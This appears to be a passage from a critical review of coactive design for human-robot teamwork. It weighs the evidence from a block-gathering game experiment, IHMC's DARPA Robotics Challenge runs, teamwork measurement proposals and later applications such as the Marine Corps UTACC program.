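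Fifteen students thought the team in treatment 3 had performed best, and four chose treatment 4. The students also preferred the agent from treatment 3 when asked which one they would like to play with again. One reason they gave was "automatic, but still have control".

The experiment found no statistically significant difference in completion time, however (p = 0.20). Average times improved at first and then got worse, as the experimenters had predicted, but times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game, while an error such as a duplicated search added about 30 seconds.

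The experimenters point out that treatment 4 was not the fastest for 83 percent of the students, but this is weak evidence of a difference between treatments. If the four treatments did not really differ, any one of them would not be the fastest for about 75 percent of students, or 18 of 24. The experiment found 20, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about one time in four.

*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, nevertheless listed time among the measures on which performance had begun to decline. A more accurate summary is that greater autonomy without support for teamwork made the agent harder to follow and led to more coordination errors, but did not measurably slow the team.

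The experiment also cannot show what caused the errors in treatment 4, because the students lost both information and the ability to tell the agent which block to fetch. It does not show that coactive design would have helped either, because no treatment combined an independent agent with better communication. A fifth treatment, in which the agent worked as in treatment 4 but announced "I am fetching the blue block", would have tested this.

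In his slides, Johnson claims more broadly that the more competent a machine is, the more it needs sophisticated skills for working with others. The game does not test this directly, because the agent was equally reliable in all four treatments, although the students delegated more to it each time.

### What teammates talk about

The 2015 paper describes a second experiment, in which twelve people played the same game in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight and could talk freely. Some people must have played in more than one team, since the teams had 28 places in total. The researchers made the order of the blocks more complex in some games, so that players depended more on one another.

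Around 60 percent of the communication was optional, such as saying which colors were in a room or that someone had picked up a block. Players mostly described rooms and assigned tasks in simple games, but mostly reported progress in complex ones.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that soft interdependence is important because players attended to it so often. This is plausible, but frequency alone does not show it, since people also chat when it makes no difference. An experiment that let some teams talk and kept others silent could have measured how much talking helped. The result is more useful as guidance for designers, who could build agents that behave as these human players did, reporting progress when the work is tightly linked and describing rooms when it is not.

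### IHMC in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The most impressive-looking evidence comes from the 2013 competition. DARPA designed it to test robots that would help after disasters, and 26 teams from eight countries qualified for the virtual round. Besides the hose task, the simulated robot had to walk through mud, hills and debris, and get into a vehicle, drive it along a road and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task over 56 hours, with 30 minutes per attempt.

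IHMC won with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage more autonomous solutions, and IHMC had accepted that a closely involved operator would use more of it. Even so, IHMC had the fourth-best bandwidth score and the third-best time among the nine teams in the published results.

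Johnson and his co-authors recorded how the operator and the robot worked together in the five hose runs. The operator used about ten prerecorded scripts in each run, and only half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and corrected them seven times. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight by retrying, making adjustments or using another approach.

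The way the operator controlled the robot's arms is the best argument for keeping several ways of doing a task. The operator normally moved an arm by dragging a virtual copy, which turned from green to red if the real arm could not reach the position. This method accounted for 99 percent of arm commands. The other 1 percent controlled individual joints, and the team says it would have failed three of the five runs without them. A designer who cut rarely used features would probably have removed joint control.

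In one driving run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back away from a building. The automatic method of shifting into reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see the problem and used another method to shift.

These records show that IHMC's system let the operator recover from failures, but they don't show that coactive design was why IHMC won. The teams differed in talent, experience, walking software and operator training as well as in design method. IHMC had worked especially hard on walking, and its robot tied with Worcester's for the fewest falls, at 12 each, while the other seven teams' robots fell 16 to 29 times. Johnson and his co-authors concede that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without the method.

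IHMC also did well with a physical robot, placing second in the December 2013 trials and again in the June 2015 finals. Three strong results are unlikely to be luck, but they don't separate the method's effect from that of the people using it, because the inventors' own institute was the competitor in each round.

The inventors say that their earlier work with drones, funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, laid the foundation for their success in the virtual round. They report no results from that work in the 2014 article, so it adds little evidence.

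In a fairer test of coactive design, several teams of similar engineers would get the same robot and preparation time, half the teams would learn the method, and outsiders would score the results. The test would be expensive, but much cheaper than a robotics competition if the task were as small as picking up a hose.

### Jobs where nobody can help

Coactive design might seem to be of no use for machines that people cannot contact, such as an underwater drone with no radio link beneath ice or an aircraft whose link an enemy has jammed.

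The method does allow for subtasks in which nobody can support the machine. Every supporter is marked red in the table, and the designer has to make the machine independent for that subtask. IHMC decided that its robot had to balance on its own, even though the communication delay with its operator was only half a second. In such cases the analysis leads to much the same design as a plan to raise the machine's autonomy, and filling in the table is mostly wasted effort.

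Few missions are out of contact from start to finish, though. People can set an underwater drone's limits before it leaves, and when it returns they need to understand what it did. Its designers therefore still have to make its behavior predictable and its records easy to interpret. Fong's robot, which asked for help and went ahead if no answer came, is a model for intermittent communication links. Going ahead works for a rock in the road, but a designer might reasonably want a weapon to wait.

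### What a buyer can measure

An interdependence table doesn't produce a number that a program manager could chart. Counting the robot's green ratings would produce one, but that number would measure how much the robot can do alone, which is again a level of autonomy. It would also reward a design in which nobody can help the robot.

The requirements themselves may be more useful to a buyer. An engineer can test a requirement such as "The operator can tell within five seconds whether the robot is holding the hose", and a lawyer can put it in a contract. It is more informative than "level 6" about whether the system will work, though a buyer would need many such requirements.

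Johnson and colleagues also proposed in 2015 to measure teamwork before, during and after a mission. Beforehand, evaluators can count the ways a team has of doing something, such as sensing an obstacle. During the mission, they can assess how well the team recognizes problems and switches between those ways. Afterward, they can measure successes, failures and time. These final results alone can mislead. Two robots that both finish a course in five minutes seem equal, but one may have half the other's top speed, while the faster one lost time by choosing bad routes.

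The number of ways to do something comes closest to a summary figure, and a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a job has four steps that must all succeed, and the team has one way of doing each, which works 90 percent of the time. The job then succeeds 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent of the time. If the team has a second, equally good way of doing each step, a step fails only when both ways fail, which happens 1 percent of the time, and the job succeeds 0.99⁴ ≈ 96 percent of the time.

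The calculation assumes that the two ways fail independently and that someone notices when the first fails. Both assumptions can be false. If a robot and its operator rely on the same faulty estimate of where the hose is, both will miss it. Counting alternatives would therefore overstate how resilient some teams are.

### Later uses of the method

Some later work applied coactive design in the Marine Corps's UTACC program (Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration), which aimed to have robots work alongside Marines and reduce their mental load. Researchers analyzed how a fire team, the Corps's smallest infantry unit, and its robots would depend on one another in an immediate action drill, and drew up design requirements. The drill is a harder case than the hose task because it involves several people and little time to ask questions. Someone would still have to build and test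 the robots to learn whether the requirements were right.

Tai, who was affiliated with the Singapore company ST Engineering, wanted to bring the method into mainstream systems engineering. His thesis recommends updating SysML, a standard language for diagrams of complex systems, so that engineers can represent teamwork between people and robots. This would address a practical weakness, since engineers changing a design can easily forget an interdependence table that is kept apart from the other design documents.

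Johnson has since worked on getting from the table, which tells engineers what to build, to working software. In his slides on coactive design, he describes Joint Activity Graphs, which represent a job's structure, its process and the points at which partners can interact. The same graph runs on every agent in the team, and each agent works from the information it has locally.

Johnson contrasts the graphs with planners, behavior trees and finite state machines, three common ways to program robots. He classifies those three as tools for a single agent and only the graphs as designed for joint activity. Johnson invented the graphs, and he compared the methods' features rather than running trials in which different teams programmed the same robot in different ways.
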